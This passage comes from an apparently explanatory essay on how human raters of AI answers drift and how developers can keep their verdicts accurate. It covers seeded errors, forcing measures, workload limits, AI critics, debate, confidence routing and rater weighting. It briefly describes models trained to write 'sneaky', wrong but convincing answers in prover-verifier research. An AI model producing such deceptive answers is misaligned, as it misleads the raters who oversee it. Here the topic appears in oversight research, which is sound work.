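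A third possibility is that screeners had become more willing to flag bags, which could explain part of the rise in detection. The system kept no usable record of false alarms on harmless bags, so its data can't rule this out. A developer who tracked only seeded errors would have the same problem. If raters lose pay for every seeded error they accept, their safest response is to reject anything doubtful, including good answers. Planting unusual but correct answers, and counting their rejection as a mistake, would make this strategy less attractive.

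Seeded errors can also make raters too strict by making errors look more common. If a model makes 2 mistakes per 100 answers and the developer adds 5 seeded ones, raters will see about 7 mistakes in 105 answers. A threshold that suits this mix is stricter than the model's own answers warrant. Airports accept the extra strictness because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily, but for most AI answers the difference in harm between accepting a mistake and rejecting a good answer is smaller. The airport data also lack a comparison group that saw no planted threats, so they show that planted threats can measure attention over years but not how well they maintain it.

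### Making people judge first

Another approach is to make people form their own view before they see the AI's. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), analysed data from 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals and tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a good replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which misidentified the ingredient.

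Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These measures reduced the share who followed a wrong suggestion about the ingredient from 64% to 48%. The three measures did not differ significantly, so the result does not show that deciding first works best.

Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since three-quarters of the suggestions were right, these figures imply that forcing also reduced how often people accepted right suggestions, from about 72% to 67%. Out of every 100 suggestions, people would have wrongly accepted about 4 fewer and wrongly rejected about 4 more.

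This trade-off would get worse as the AI improved. If acceptance rates stayed the same and 95% of suggestions were right, forcing would prevent about 1 false acceptance per 100 suggestions and cause about 5 false rejections. Forcing would then be worth using only where a false acceptance did much more harm than a false rejection. The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it does not show whether people would keep thinking for themselves after weeks of the same routine.

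Forcing measures can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The measures worked least well for people who do not enjoy demanding thinking.

A rater with a fact-checking assistant makes a first judgement by giving a verdict before seeing the assistant's. A rater who works alone would have to answer the question before reading the model's answer, which could take longer than the rating itself. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes prompts that would be quicker for long answers. In one, people name an assumption behind a step in the AI's plan. In another, they pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed.

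### Making it cheaper to check and correct

Raters may accept answers because finding or reporting a mistake takes too much effort. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people weigh whether an AI's explanation is worth engaging with. *AI Watchdog* supports this with five experiments involving 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A long explanation may therefore be useless to a rater who has to reconstruct every step, while a link to the exact sentence in a source could save several minutes.

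Making corrections easier has a less certain benefit. If raters didn't have to type corrections, as they did in the experiment with emissions tables, they would probably accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. Requiring equal effort to accept or reject an answer still makes sense.

### Workload and warning signs

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer sessions at an airport for four months, letting 22 screeners work for up to an hour while 19 others kept to the usual limit. At low and average workloads, detection held steady over a session. At high workloads, screeners sped up and caught fewer of the test threats projected into the X-ray images as the session went on. The researchers also describe an earlier airport study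 in which detection fell from 94% to 87% over half an hour when screeners inspected more than 5.4 images a minute.

Screeners in the longer sessions could stop when they felt tired, and on average they stopped after about 35 minutes. Those still working near the end of the hour were probably the most alert, so the study may underestimate the decline. Screeners also sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session continued, which suggests they became more lenient as well as faster.

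In a larger study, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) analysed two years of data from 1,482 screeners. They also found that detection fell during a session, and faster at high workloads, but these effects were small compared with the differences between screeners. For people rating AI answers, this suggests limiting items per minute as well as session length, and giving at least as much attention to who does the rating. Slower work produces fewer verdicts for the same money, but unlike a general warning to be sceptical, it gives raters no reason to reject good answers.

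In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose watching for signs that a reviewer's attention is fading. Reviews may get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the work becomes more complex. Reviewers may also disagree with the AI less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in the work and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. They have not tested these measures, and they warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that people may learn to game.

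Shorter reviews can also mean that a rater has become more skilled, so a developer should confirm a warning sign by testing the rater on answers whose quality is already known. The developer should also allow for some mistakes before intervening. A careful rater who accepts 10% of seeded errors has a 65% chance of accepting at least one in ten. If the developer intervenes only after three accepted errors, the chance of wrongly flagging this rater falls to 7%, while a rater who accepts 40% still has an 83% chance of being flagged.

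Holding raters accountable for their verdicts may also help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The paper proposes that AI researchers should have to explain selected pieces of work to an independent auditor without AI help, and that development of the work should pause if they can't. A rating company could similarly ask raters to explain a few randomly chosen verdicts. These should include both acceptances and rejections, so that neither becomes the easier option.

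### Critiques, debates and sharing the work with AI

AI critiques can help raters find mistakes, but a critic that looks only for faults may also persuade them to reject good answers. Suppose a rater accepts 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A critic then persuades the rater to reject half of the bad answers they would have accepted, but also a tenth of the good ones. The rater now accepts 72% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If 60 of every 100 answers are good, total mistakes rise slightly, from 20 to about 21. If 90 are good, they rise from 20 to about 26. A critic that does little harm in an early round could therefore do much more in a later one, when more of the answers are good.

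Jain and colleagues describe earlier work on CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for criticising answers, as promising but mixed. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A developer who wants the most accurate verdicts might therefore leave people out, but this would remove an independent check on CriticGPT.

Debate gives the rater arguments for both verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, debate prevented the over-reliance that a single argument had caused, but it did not help raters on the sentences the assistant had judged correctly. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the arguments. In the earlier experiments they review, debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not, such as the contents of a text the judge hadn't read.

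Routing divides the work according to the AI's confidence. Jain and colleagues used the fact-checking model's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the majority vote of human raters otherwise. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%. When the human raters also saw search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%. The researchers picked a cut-off that worked especially well on these same sentences, which may slightly inflate the results.

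Some of the second improvement may come from practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again. But routing with unaided raters still helped in the third wave, reaching 90.3%, so it is one of the few remedies that worked in more than one wave of tests with people.

Its main weakness is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The published accuracies imply that the model misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 or so went through unchecked. Sending people a random sample of the high-confidence items would show whether such mistakes were becoming more common.

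Developers may be slow to adopt these methods. Critiques and debate are forms of scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems that outperform people. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Answers that people can check

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. OpenAI did this over several rounds in its 2024 prover-verifier games, but only for school mathematics problems with known answers. For a legal opinion or a medical explanation, a developer may not know which answers to reward.

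A model that learns to write wrong but convincing answers, like the "sneaky" solutions in that experiment, could also supply new seeded errors each round, which would help keep them from going out of date. But these errors might be more deceptive than the main model's natural mistakes, which would make raters look worse at catching errors than they are.

The later proposal to have a second model rewrite finished solutions should avoid the loss of accuracy. But because the rewriter keeps the final answer, it will also make some confused wrong solutions clear. If raters take clarity as a sign of correctness, they will accept more wrong solutions as well as more right ones. A developer should therefore test rewrites on known wrong answers as well as right ones before using them in training.

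Showing the full solution seems to be better than showing part of it. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which people relied on wrong answers less when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. It also reports that people were better able to check a data analysis when it was divided into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit.

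### Feedback after the consequences

Some answers are easier to judge once somebody has used them. Advice on repairing a boiler may sound convincing, but by the next day the owner will know whether the boiler works. If developers collected feedback at that point, a model would gain less from merely sounding right. This could also reduce flattery, because a user who enjoys praise for a business plan may rate that answer lower after losing money on the plan.

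Outcomes usually don't reveal which rejected answers were good, because nobody uses them. Suppose the round-one rater judges 100 answers, 60 of them good, and accepts 56. People will use those 56 and discover that 8 are bad, but they won't learn that 12 of the 44 rejected answers were good. A developer who learns only from failures will keep making raters stricter, and false rejections will increase unnoticed. Where a mistake would do little harm, trying out a random sample of rejected answers would correct this. In this example, a sample of ten would contain two or three good answers on average.

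Feedback based on outcomes also arrives late. If outcomes take three months to appear and the developer trains a new model every month, the feedback is about a model three versions old. It can still show which kinds of answer tend to fail, but it may miss new kinds of error.

Telling raters how answers turned out could make them too strict, because failures lower trust more than successes raise it. It could also make them too lenient, because feedback in visual search strengthened people's tendency to miss rare targets. A monthly summary of how often raters accepted bad answers and rejected good ones, along with the share of answers that turned out to be good, might be safer than reporting only individual failures as they occur. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same raters for several months.

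### Weighting verdicts when raters change

If raters still drift, the developer can use a time-varying rater model to adjust how much the AI learns from each verdict. For each rater in each round, the rater model estimates the share of good answers accepted (*H*) and the share of bad answers accepted (*F*). An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is good by *H* / *F*, and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − *H*) / (1 − *F*). The table assumes 60% of the answers are good.

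| Rater | *H* | *F* | Chance that an accepted answer is good | Chance that a rejected answer is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 86% | 27% |
| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 73% | 23% |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 94% | 44% |

A lenient rater's acceptances are weak evidence, but their rejections are slightly more informative than the balanced rater's. The reverse is true of the strict rater. Acceptances and rejections should therefore be weighted separately, because giving all of a drifting rater's verdicts less weight would waste good information. Separate weighting also avoids the main drawback of making raters more sceptical, because it can discount doubtful acceptances without causing anyone to reject more good answers.

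Each rater sees few known answers per round, which makes it hard to estimate *F* from one round alone. A developer can combine rounds and give older ones less weight, but the estimate will lag behind changes in the rater's *F*. Suppose each round counts half as much as the one after it, and a rater's *F* suddenly rises from 20% to 40%. With many past rounds of equal size, the estimate would be 30% after the first new round, 35% after the second and 37.5% after the third. Giving old rounds even less weight would reduce the lag but make the estimate noisier.

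The same idea works for preference comparisons. If raters record the wrong choice 35% of the time on hard subjects, an answer that should win 73% of comparisons will win only 57%. A developer who knows the error rate can subtract 0.35 from 0.57 and divide by 0.3 to recover the 73%. But the correction works only for random mistakes, not for systematic ones like those in Ye and colleagues' simulations.

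Giving old comparisons less weight makes sense if they concern answers the model no longer writes. But a comparison's age is a poor measure of its accuracy, since raters may have judged an early model's simple answers better than they can judge the current ones. Meta's approach for Llama 3 is a reasonable compromise. It kept old comparisons for the reward model but used mainly recent ones for the language model.

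Discarding near-ties, which Meta also did, removes many verdicts that are little better than guesses, but it can also shift training towards easy subjects. Suppose a developer starts with 500 comparisons on easy subjects and 500 on hard ones. If raters call 10% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard pairs too close to judge, discarding those pairs reduces the hard subjects' share from half to 36%. Sending some of the discarded hard pairs to experts would restore part of the balance and show how many were real ties.
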